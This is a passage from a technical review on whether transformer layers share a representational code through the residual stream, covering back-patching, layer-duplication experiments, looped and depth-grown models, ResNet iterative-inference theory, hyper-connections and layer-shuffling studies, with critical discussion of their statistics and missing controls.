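They found that the early layers do the first step at the token "Imagine", where the stream comes to encode Lennon. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token, "is", where later layers retrieve Yoko Ono. But each layer has its own weights, so a fact stored in the early layers may be missing from the later ones. If only the early layers associate Lennon with Yoko Ono, the information about Lennon reaches "is" after those layers have run.

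To locate these steps, Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into an unrelated prompt and has the model describe what that state encodes. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the intermediate answer first became readable at layer 7.7 on average and the final answer at layer 16.9. These averages are for questions the model answered correctly. The method found the intermediate answer in only 49% of those questions and the final answer in only 71%.

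The timing of the intermediate answer differs less between correctly answered and failed questions than one might expect from the explanation. In LLaMA 3 8B, the intermediate answer appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. But in two of the six models, it appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

Biran and colleagues then tested whether another pass through earlier layers could repair the failures. They chose questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer both halves separately. In a method they call *back-patching*, they recorded the stream at one token after a later layer, then reran the prompt with that vector inserted at the same token in an earlier layer. For example, they could take the state at "is" after layer 20, which might contain Lennon, and insert it after layer 8. Layers 9 to 20 would then run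 a second time at that token and could retrieve his spouse.

The table shows the share of failed questions that back-patching repaired:

| Model | Failed questions tested | Repaired at the end of the first step ("Imagine") | Repaired at the last token ("is") |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 595 | 57% | 58% |
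| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63% | 62% |

These shares are upper limits on what the method could achieve with a perfect choice of layers. A question counts as repaired if any pair of layers produces the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of hitting the answer by accident, 39% of questions would count as repaired:

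$$1 - 0.999^{496} \approx 39\%.$$

The attempts aren't really independent, and a disturbed model is unlikely to produce "Yoko Ono" by luck. A common answer, such as the name of a large country, might come up more easily. A comparison with states from unrelated prompts would show how often correct answers appear by luck, but the main results don't include one. The finding that correctly answered questions stay correct in 100% of cases has the same weakness, since a question counts as staying correct if just one pair of layers leaves the answer unchanged.

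At the last token of LLaMA 2 13B, back-patching worked best from upper layers into lower ones. We would expect this if lower layers can read a result from much later layers and contribute a fact that the upper layers lack.

But the inserted state may already have held the final answer. Patchscopes could decode that answer at the last token in 33–65% of failed questions, depending on the model. In those cases, the extra pass may have strengthened an existing answer without looking anything up, as in the second row of the chain example. Analyzing the failures with a decodable answer separately would help settle this.

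Patchscopes also reports evidence against a uniform code. In LLaMA 2 13B, the method recovered the intermediate answer from late states at the first-step token almost exclusively when it inserted those states after the final layer. So even if some late states work in earlier layers, we can't assume that most do.

Scale is another obstacle. In GPT-2 XL the stream's norm grows by about 4.5% per layer over most of its depth, so a state moved back 15 layers would have almost twice the norm of the one it replaces. The earlier layers' updates would still be their usual size, so they would make up only about half their usual share of the stream. If LLaMA's stream grows in a similar way, back-patching reduces the influence of the early layers' updates, whether helpful or harmful.

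Biran and colleagues have no rule for choosing the layers in advance, so they don't propose back-patching as a way to run models. They expect that prompting a model to write out its intermediate steps would work far better.

### Running a block twice in a finished model

Back-patching repeats layers at one token. Several hobbyists and researchers have instead repeated a block of layers at every token, without changing the weights. Every original layer still runs, unlike in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, which replaced the middle layers with copies of the centre one.

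The best-known results come from David Ng, a hobbyist who publishes under the name dnhkng. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, dnhkng recounts how a model with seven repeated middle layers reached first place on a public leaderboard in 2024. The starting point was *calme 2.1 qwen2 72b*, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2-72B. The leaderboard scores before and after were:

| Benchmark | Before | With seven layers repeated | Change |
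|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.63 | 79.96 | −1.67 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 57.33 | 58.77 | +1.44 |
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 36.03 | 38.97 | +2.94 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.45 | 17.90 | +0.45 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 20.15 | 23.72 | +3.57 |
| MMLU-PRO (academic and professional knowledge) | 49.05 | 49.20 | +0.15 |
| Average | 43.61 | 44.75 | +1.14 |

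Ng used a few hard arithmetic questions and a test of emotional understanding to choose the block, not the leaderboard's benchmarks, so the leaderboard was a fair test of the choice. But the gain is small, and almost all of it comes from MATH and MuSR. The loss on IFEval shows that the second pass makes the model worse at some tasks.

For the question of types, the more important result is that the model still works at all. The first repeated layer received a stream from seven layers later than in training, and the layer after the block received one that had been through the block twice. If each of these layers needed its input encoded in a way specific to its depth, the scores should have collapsed.

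### Search and retest

Ng later ran a much larger search on Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model with 64 layers. The search covered single blocks, combinations of blocks, and single layers repeated up to eight times. A statistical model trained on 4,411 measured configurations then ranked two million candidates.

The search used 16 arithmetic questions and 16 emotional scenarios. With so few items and so many candidates, the winners probably scored well partly by luck. The best single block, layers 24 to 34, raised the arithmetic score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as two more correct answers would.

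Ng therefore tested the 397 best candidates again on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 scenarios. Four of them were the best for their size:

| Repeated layers | Arithmetic | Emotional understanding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | +0.018 | +0.095 | +0.112 |
| 31–33 | +0.021 | +0.097 | +0.118 |
| 30–34 | +0.028 | +0.098 | +0.126 |
| 26–33 | +0.028 | +0.101 | +0.129 |

On the small tests, the best single block gained 0.210 in total and the best combination gained 0.240. In the retest, nothing gained more than 0.129. Luck in the first round probably explains much of the drop, though the new arithmetic set also had a different mix of questions. The retest was also subject to selection bias, because Ng picked the four winners from 397 candidates using the same questions that determined their final scores.

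The small tests were unreliable. When Ng repeated single layers, no repeat raised the score on the 16 emotional scenarios by more than 0.013, but on the larger set a single repeat of layer 33 raised it by 0.095.

dnhkng interprets the results as evidence for circuits that span several layers and have to run as a whole, with a core around layers 30 to 34. The table doesn't support this well for emotional understanding, since layer 33 alone provides about 94% of the gain of the largest block. Arithmetic fits the idea better, but its gains are small.

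Ng also offers a reason why middle layers can run twice. Ng compares the hidden states for an English fact, an English poem and their Chinese translations. Averaged over the layers, the hidden states for a text and its translation had a cosine similarity of 0.920, compared with 0.882 for different texts in the same language. Ng concludes that the middle layers work in a format independent of language, so one layer's output can go back into another.

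The first half of that argument is plausible, though it rests on four sentences. The second half doesn't follow, because the comparison is always between two texts at the same layer. Every layer could represent meaning independently of language and still use different directions from the previous layer.

Ng also ran the comparison after subtracting the four texts' average vector at each layer, and different texts in the same language then had negative similarities. Some negative values are unavoidable, because four vectors of equal length that average to zero have pairwise similarities averaging exactly −1/3. If the translations score well above zero, other pairs must score below it.

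### Sharp boundaries and missing controls

A Hacker News post from March 2026, *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*, reports much larger effects from the same method. In Devstral-24B, its author ran layers 12 to 14 twice and tested 50 questions per benchmark:

| Benchmark | Unaltered | Layers 12–14 repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.48 | 0.64 |
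| MBPP (short programs) | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The rise on MBPP was only three questions and could be partly chance, as could the rise on GSM8K. The rise in logical deduction, from 11 correct answers to 38, is too large to be chance, but the starting score is suspicious. In a later run the author used a version of this task with five answer options, where guessing scores 0.20. If the first run used it too, the unaltered model did no better than guessing, perhaps because it gave answers in a form the scoring program didn't accept. The author reported that the later run did much better on GSM8K but slightly worse in the other categories, so it may not have reproduced the headline result.

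According to the post, moving the block by a single layer removes the benefit or makes the model worse. If a shared code among the middle layers were all that mattered, layers 11 to 13 would be able to use their own output as input about as well as layers 12 to 14. Small tests could produce such sharp boundaries by chance. If the boundaries are real, the effect of repeating a block must also depend on which computations begin and end inside it. Circuits of different lengths overlap, so any one block would repeat all of some circuits and only part of others.

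The location of the useful blocks also varies between models. *CircuitProbe* (2026) places them at layers 7 to 9 in Qwen2.5-32B and 12 to 14 in Devstral-24B, with no known relation to a model's depth, width or training data. It proposes finding them without benchmarks, by measuring how quickly the size of each layer's change to the stream stabilizes.

*Qwen3.8 27B RYS GGUF*, a third release, gives the most careful test. Repeating layers 16 to 19 raised the model's score on a small reasoning probe by 11.76 percentage points, which is what two extra correct answers out of 17 would give. On 1,006 cases from a benchmark for calling software functions, the gain was 0.60 points. Only the altered model was right in 36 of those cases and only the original in 30, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.539). Scores fell by 0.99 points on emotional understanding and also fell on mathematics.

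*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports more favourable results from repeating a range of layers in unmodified models, with modest but consistent accuracy gains across several benchmarks. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) duplicated only the attention part of layers. Repeating the first layers this way once or twice often improved performance significantly, whereas Ng found that repeating those layers in full did harm. Attention layers write much less varied updates without the MLPs in between, so the two kinds of repetition may not test the same thing.

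A reader of the Hacker News post suggested another explanation for the gains: fine-tuning may have left a model with a habit that hurts its reasoning, and running the layers twice may disrupt it. One way to test this would be to skip those layers. If that also raised the score, the second pass would probably be helping by disrupting the habit, not by adding a step of reasoning. Two other useful controls would be doubling the layers' update, $x + 2F(x)$, and repeating a random block of the same size. Ng's published comparisons include many other blocks, but they don't test skipping the layers or doubling their update.

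The evidence from finished models therefore suggests that many middle layers can work with a stream from several layers later without much harm, at least on the benchmarks used. Some of these layers might also read their own earlier results and build on them, but none of these experiments isolates that effect.

### Training after the copy

Depth up-scaling also duplicates layers, but then trains the enlarged model further. Kim and colleagues used it in 2023 to build SOLAR 10.7B from a 32-layer model. They took two copies, dropped the last eight layers of one and the first eight of the other, and joined the rest into a stack of 48:

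$$1, 2, \ldots, 24,\; 9, 10, \ldots, 32.$$

Layers 9 to 24 thus appear twice, and the second copy of layer 9 receives the output of the first copy of layer 24. Without the cuts, layer 1 would have received the output of layer 32, a far greater mismatch.

The enlarged model at first did worse than the original, but recovered quickly with further training. The initial loss suggests that layer 9 couldn't use layer 24's output as well as its normal input. The recovery shows that the mismatch was easy to repair, which is consistent with a partly shared code. We can infer little else about the original model's code from the recovery, because further training could change the two copies of each layer independently.

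dnhkng likewise suspects that most of the remaining inefficiency in the repeated models comes from the junction where the stream returns to an earlier layer. Ng suggests fine-tuning only the layers at the junction but hasn't tried it. If a small adjustment there were enough, that would be better evidence for a nearly shared code than retraining the whole stack.

### Models that learn to loop

Some models run the same block several times throughout training. If $P$ stands for the first layers, $R$ for the repeated block and $C$ for the last layers, a model with $r$ repetitions computes

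$$C\big(R^{\,r}(P(x))\big).$$

The same weights in $R$ have to process the output of $P$ on the first pass and the output of $R$ on every later one. If $R$ couldn't use its own output as input, the later passes would be useless or harmful, and training would correct this. Training an ordinary model applies no such pressure, because layer 10 never runs on the output of layer 16.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) writes $(k \otimes L)$ for $k$ layers that run $L$ times. A $(12 \otimes 2)$ model has as many parameters as an ordinary 12-layer model but does as much computation as a 24-layer one. The paper compared models with four layers repeated $D/4$ times to ordinary $D$-layer models. On simple tasks isolating basic kinds of reasoning, the looped models improved with depth at least as much as the ordinary ones. At a depth of 24, the looped model would have a sixth as many layer weights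 as the ordinary one.

The paper also tested *middle looping*, which gives the first and last layers their own weights and repeats only the block between them. This reflects the view that the outer layers have a special role, which is consistent with the damage caused by swapping or deleting them.

Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses this arrangement. According to *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Huginn shows that repeating a few central layers can substitute for greater depth and improve reasoning without more parameters. Before Huginn's block runs again, a learned matrix combines the block's previous output with the original input. This matrix could translate between two codes if the block read one and wrote the other. Even a model built to loop may therefore use different codes for reading and writing, as long as it has a component that converts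 one into the other.

A model can also learn to loop its layers late in training. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) introduced repetition during the cooldown, the final phase, when training steps become smaller, and tried each of a model's six four-layer blocks. Layers 8 to 11 and 12 to 15 were consistently among the best choices, and layers 8 to 11 were often the best for reasoning tasks. Repeating the middle blocks more times consistently helped models that had gained layers during training. The middle layers seem to need comparatively little retraining before they can use their own output as input, but these models did receive that retraining, unlike Qwen and Devstral.

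## Does the residual connection cause the sharing, or does training?

A transformer with random weights already has all its skip connections, so whatever changes during training can't come from the architecture alone. The skip connections give all layers common coordinates, as the rotation argument showed, and carry each update forward unaltered. They don't determine which directions the layers use or whether the layers still work in another order. Training has a large effect on these. For example, one image-recognition transformer performs at chance when its layers are shuffled, but reaches 63% accuracy in random order after extra training on shuffled layers.

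### Refining one estimate

The main theory of how skip connections encourage sharing comes from work on ResNets. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) divides a ResNet into stages, which are groups of blocks whose stream has the same size. It proposes that the first block of a stage roughly estimates each feature and the later blocks improve the estimate while the feature keeps its place in the stream, so the blocks in a stage in effect share a code. The paper questions the common view that every layer builds a new level of representation, such as edges, then shapes, then objects.

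Let $a_i^k$ be the value of feature $i$ after block $k$, and $A_i$ the value it is approaching. The theory requires the estimate to be right on average over all images:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[a_i^k - A_i\right] = 0.$$

Subtracting this condition for block $k-1$ gives $\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - a_i^{k-1}] = 0$, so each block's update must average zero.

Greff and colleagues checked this with 5,000 images in a 50-layer ResNet. In three of its four stages, the average error was close to zero, and the errors varied less with each successive block. The last stage seemed to underestimate the final values.

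These results are weaker evidence than they look. The true $A_i$ is unknown, so the obvious substitute is the feature's value at the end of the stage. Suppose four blocks each add an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Measured against the final value, the errors after the first three blocks average zero and have standard deviations of about 1.7, 1.4 and 1. The errors shrink because fewer updates remain, even though no block refines an estimate.

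A picture of a single filter is more direct evidence. In the first of three blocks, six of the nine image patches that activated the filter most showed bright reflections and three showed light sources. In later blocks, eight of the nine showed reflections, so the filter had become more selective while still responding to the same feature.

### Why small steps keep the code stable

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, explain why training might produce this refinement. Let $\mathcal{L}(x)$ be the loss if the output layer read the stream $x$ directly, as the logit lens does. For a small update $F(x)$,

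$$\mathcal{L}(x + F(x)) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + F(x)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(x).$$

The update a block adds to the stream $x$ lowers the loss if it points partly against the gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)$. Training therefore favours blocks that act like small steps of gradient descent, applied to the stream instead of the weights.

In a language model, we can write the gradient out. Leaving normalisation aside, it is

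$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_v (p_v - y_v)\,w_v,$$

where $w_v$ is the unembedding vector of token $v$, $p_v$ is the probability that the logit lens gives it, and $y_v$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The vectors $w_v$ are the same at every depth. Layers that improve the prediction directly therefore have to use the same code for tokens, and small updates change the factors $p_v - y_v$ only a little from one layer to the next.

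Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens with unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the first token is correct. If the stream is (0, 0), both probabilities are 0.5, the loss is 0.69 and its gradient with respect to the stream is (−0.5, 0.5). Adding (0.2, −0.2) to the stream lowers the loss to 0.51 and changes the gradient to (−0.4, 0.4). The gradient's direction is the same, so the next layer can write the same vector and lower the loss again.

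Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between blocks' updates and the gradient in four kinds of ResNet trained on small photographs. The cosine was negative for all blocks, and in the deeper networks it was most negative for the later blocks. The later blocks' updates were also small, as the approximation requires. Each block in the last stage raised accuracy only slightly, often by correcting narrow misclassifications.

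The early blocks in two of the networks didn't fit this pattern. The first block's update was up to twice as long as the stream entering the block, and removing that block was catastrophic. The other two networks have extra convolutions in the skip path where the stream changes size, and their early blocks changed the stream less.

A network may therefore need at least one place where it can thoroughly re-encode its input, whether in a convolution or in its first blocks. This fits Lad and colleagues' finding that a language model's first layer works like an extension of the embedding. But the four ResNets also differed in depth and width, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the convolutions.

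The theory has a larger gap for circuits, because it counts only an update's direct effect on the output. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head writes a record that the output layer can't use. The record's dot product with the gradient may be zero, and the loss falls only when the induction head reads it. The theory therefore explains why layers that write predictions would share a code, but not why layers that pass intermediate results to each other would.

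Refinement doesn't give the blocks the same role either. When Jastrzębski and colleagues made blocks share weights during training without other changes, the magnitude of the stream grew out of control and the network overfitted, although simple changes reduced the problem. Greff and colleagues cite other work in which sharing weights within a stage did little harm.

### Plain stacks

Without skip connections, training puts much less pressure on layers to represent information in the same way. In a plain stack, each layer's output can be rotated differently without changing what the network computes, because the weights can absorb the rotations. For example, swapping layers in a stack of identical layers changes nothing, but adding such rotations can produce an equivalent network that a swap would break. All these networks have the same loss, so minimizing it doesn't favor the one that tolerates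 swaps.

The experiments fit this argument. When Zhao and colleagues swapped neighbouring layers in small plain networks, performance fell to chance. The same happened when Veit and colleagues deleted any layer from a VGG network.

*Residual Streams*, an undated blog post, reports that removing the skip connection at any point destroys a trained network's performance, but it shows no data. Even if true, this is weak evidence about whether layers share a code, because a layer that has learned to write a small correction can't supply the whole vector when the connection is removed, whatever code it uses.

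### Streams that change size

A ResNet's stream usually changes shape between stages. In the 54-block network that Jastrzębski and colleagues examined, it starts with 16 channels of 32 × 32 numbers each, changes to 32 channels of 16 × 16, and ends with 64 channels of 8 × 8. At the two boundaries, the skip path needs a conversion $P$:

$$x_k = P\,x_{k-1} + F_k(x_{k-1}).$$

A learned $P$ can map a feature to a new direction, so blocks before and after the boundary need not represent features the same way.

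*Residual Streams* found that the blocks' updates outweigh what the shortcut carries across these boundaries, so features on the two sides don't line up. The paper also tested image networks with more and more blocks removed from the start or end. Accuracy changed sharply when the removed blocks included one that lowers the resolution.

A similar jump appeared at layer 20 of RoBERTa-large and layer 9 of RoBERTa-base, text transformers whose layers all have the same shape. The author can't explain the jumps but suspects fine-tuning. If the jumps are real, training can create a sharp boundary even where the architecture has none.

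Veit and colleagues' shuffling results say nothing about sharing across stages, because they only swapped blocks whose streams had the same shape.

### Gates, parallel streams and attention over layers

Highway networks multiply the stream by a gate as well as adding to it:

$$y = T(x)\odot H(x) + (1 - T(x))\odot x.$$

$H(x)$ is the layer's new output, and the gate $T(x)$ contains a number between 0 and 1 for each place in the stream. Where that number is near 1, the new output replaces what was there.

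According to Greff and colleagues, trained highway networks copy most features for any input and replace only a few. Deleting a layer from these networks usually does little harm, so a network can tolerate deletions without a purely additive stream, as long as it carries most of the stream forward.

Greff and colleagues also found a case where gates worked better than addition. They varied a few layers that turn a word's spelling into a vector for a language model. Perplexity was 92.6 with plain layers, 91.3 with ordinary skip connections, and 79.1 with highway layers, which use gates. They suggest that the task requires the model to replace some features depending on others, which is difficult with addition alone.

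Hyper-connections multiply the stream instead of gating it. If the rows of $X_l$ are $n$ parallel streams, a layer computes

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\,F_l(A_l X_l).$$

$A_l$ contains the weights for reading, $C_l$ those for writing and $B_l$ those for mixing the streams. With a single stream and all three weights set to 1, this is the ordinary residual connection.

These weights multiply whole streams, so they can strengthen, weaken or reverse a feature but can't rotate it to a new direction. All streams therefore share coordinates. However, hyper-connections make private channels easier to form. If layer 5 writes only to stream 1, layer 6 reads only from stream 2, and the two streams don't mix, layer 6 doesn't receive the update even if it reads along the direction layer 5 wrote in.

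In *mHC* (2025), DeepSeek reports that unrestricted mixing makes training unstable because the streams no longer pass through layers unchanged. Its manifold-constrained version requires $B_l$ to be doubly stochastic, which means its entries are never negative and each row and column sums to 1. DeepSeek's V4 models use this version, and according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the constraint ensures that mixing can't enlarge the streams.

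The constraint also preserves something close to an ordinary residual stream. Because each column sums to 1, mixing doesn't change the sum of all streams, which remains a running total of the updates, each with its own weight. Only the differences between streams can fade. Take two streams with

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

and a feature with strength 4 in the first stream and 0 in the second. One mixing step gives 3.6 and 0.4, and ten steps give about 2.2 and 1.8. The total is still 4, but the feature is no longer private to one stream.

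How a model divides work among its streams also depends on training. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains different streams on different objectives.

Other designs replace the running sum with attention over earlier layers' outputs. Each layer then receives its own weighted sum of those outputs, much as an attention head takes a weighted sum over tokens. A layer can give an outdated update almost no weight, so no component has to erase it. If each weight is a single number, this design also leaves each update's direction unchanged.

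No published work appears to test swapping or shuffling layers in models with hyper-connections or attention over layers. Such a test would have to specify whether a layer's connection weights move with it or stay at its old depth, since the two versions could give quite different results.

### Training with a random layer order

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024), in *LayerShuffle*, changed the training and left the architecture alone. They took two image-recognition transformers with 12 layers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B, which others had already trained in the normal order. They then fine-tuned them with a new random layer order for every batch of images. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models in the normal order:

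| Model and test | Normal fine-tuning, normal order | Normal fine-tuning, random order | LayerShuffle, normal order | LayerShuffle, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82.6% | 0.1% | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.1% | 76.6% | 66.6% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 89.6% | 0.6% | 64.4% | 54.3% |
| DeiT-B, CIFAR-100 | 87.3% | 0.5% | 75.0% | 65.0% |

When their layers ran in random order, the normally trained models did no better than guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes or CIFAR-100's 100. Skip connections are therefore not enough to make layers work in any order. Suitable training can make them do so, but it lowers accuracy in the normal order by 5 to 25 percentage points.

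The LayerShuffle models still did about 10 percentage points better with their layers in the normal order than in a random one. Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to the models' original training. They didn't train any model from scratch with random orders, so the results might be different without that original training.

Freiberger and colleagues recorded one layer's outputs at different positions and found that they varied with the position, with those from the earliest positions forming a separate group. Layers also tended to write larger updates near their original positions and smaller ones elsewhere. A layer that receives an unfamiliar stream can thus add little to it, and the skip connection carries the stream forward mostly unchanged. So part of the robustness may come from layers making small updates, which requires no shared code.

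Giving the layers their current position made little difference. It raised ViT-B/16's ImageNet accuracy with layers in random order by 0.8 points and lowered DeiT-B's by 0.7. In another version, a small classifier identified a layer's position from its output in 99.99% of cases. Freiberger and colleagues conclude that a layer's input is enough to determine its position. But they trained the layers and the classifiers together, so training may have made the layers' positions easy to detect.

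They also tested LayerDrop, an older method that leaves out random layers during training but keeps the rest in order. The LayerDrop model still worked with layers missing but failed whenever the remaining ones ran in random order. Training can therefore make a network robust to removing layers without making it robust to reordering them.

### Growing a model from its middle

The depth-grown models described earlier tolerate swaps of whole blocks much better than ordinary models do. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* tests two ways of growing them, both of which repeatedly insert copies of four layers near the middle. With eight layers, the first growth step gives:

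| Method | Layers after one growth step |
|---|---|
| MIDAS | 1, 2, 3, 4, **1, 2, 3, 4**, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| LIDAS | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, **3, 4, 5, 6**, 7, 8 |

The copies start out identical to their originals, and further training lets them diverge. The finished models have the same architecture as an ordinary one, and growing them made training 1.29 times as fast. With 1.7 billion parameters, they scored as follows:

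| Test | Ordinary | MIDAS | LIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 13.8 | 16.1 | 18.6 |
| Simple reasoning tasks | 34.8 | 40.9 | 47.3 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 50.1 | 50.8 | 51.4 |
| Factual questions without a source text | 18.6 | 18.5 | 19.1 |

The gains are mostly in reasoning and are less consistent in smaller models. At 360 million parameters, the MIDAS model scored 28.2 on the simple reasoning tasks, below the ordinary model's 30.1.

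In each middle block of the grown models, the attention updates grow from the first layer to the last, relative to the residual stream. Skipping a block's second layer disrupts the third layer most, and the third layer reads directly from almost all earlier layers.

Order within a block matters. Reversing four consecutive layers harmed the grown models far more than swapping blocks did, especially when the reversal crossed a block boundary. Reversals among the later layers harmed the ordinary model less.

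The blocks of a grown model have nearly the same role, but the layers inside each block have different roles. The blocks are similar because they began as copies. Their MLP weights remained similar after training, whereas those of the ordinary model's blocks had cosine similarities near zero. Swapping two similar blocks therefore gives little evidence about whether different circuits would come to share a code on their own. The result does show that how a model was trained affects which parts its skip connections let us rearrange.

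### How Pythia's layers diverge

EleutherAI published copies of its Pythia models from many points in training, so one can follow a single architecture from random weights to the finished model. Garcia used these copies to track the gap between the replacement and swap scores for neighbouring layers. Both models have 24 layers. The average gap, in nats, grew as follows:

| Model | Random weights | After 143,000 steps |
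|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.035 | 0.263 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.034 | 0.403 |

When Garcia included pairs up to three layers apart, the gap in the 1.4B model fell from 0.026 to −0.005 by step 1,000, then rose to 0.347. During that rise, the gap grew for 92% of the pairs.

The architecture stayed the same, so training caused the change. Garcia interprets this as layers developing specialised functions that a copy of a neighbouring layer can't replace, while their order matters less. This specialisation is uneven. In the finished 1.4B model, the median gap was 0.067 but the largest was 2.36. In both models, the largest gap came from a pair of layers at the edge of the network.

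Layers with random weights compute different functions from one another, but the gap starts small because an untrained model gives all tokens similar probabilities, whichever layers it runs. Part of the gap's growth may therefore reflect predictions becoming more sensitive to any change.

Dividing the swap score by the replacement score should reduce this problem. In 24-layer models that Garcia trained from scratch, the average ratio rose from about 0.37 after 2,000 steps to 0.60 after 10,000. After 30,000 steps in a longer run, it reached 0.68 with rotary position signals and 0.82 with learned ones. So swaps became more harmful relative to replacements during training in these models, even though the gap in the Pythia models grew.

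The harm from a swap also depends on how far apart the layers are. In a 16-layer model with rotary signals, which Garcia trained on 2 billion tokens, the median ratio was 0.35 for neighbouring layers and 1.16 for layers three apart, so a swap at the longer distance typically did slightly more harm than a replacement.

The Pythia results are thus evidence that training gives layers different roles. We can't tell from them whether the layers' codes also diverge, because Garcia measured the models' predictions and not the directions in which layers write.

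### The missing comparison

No experiment described so far separates the effect of the skip connection from that of training in a language model. LayerShuffle and depth growth vary the training but keep the skip connections. Garcia's models trained from scratch differ in their position signals, depth and length of training, but all have skip connections. Zhao and colleagues compared networks with and without skip connections, but tested only small image networks.

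A controlled test would train four versions of one language model, with or without skip connections and with a fixed or a random layer order. Researchers would measure the effects of swaps and replacements, and the directions of individual features, in all four. The versions would need similar losses before any rearrangement, which is hard because deep networks without skip connections train poorly.

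One could also weaken the connection gradually instead of removing it:

$$x_k = \lambda\,x_{k-1} + F_k(x_{k-1}),$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0.9$, only about 8% of an update would survive 24 layers unless later layers renewed it. If features kept their directions even at low values of $\lambda$, training would be enough to maintain a shared code. If the directions drifted apart as $\lambda$ fell, the skip connection would be responsible for much of the sharing.
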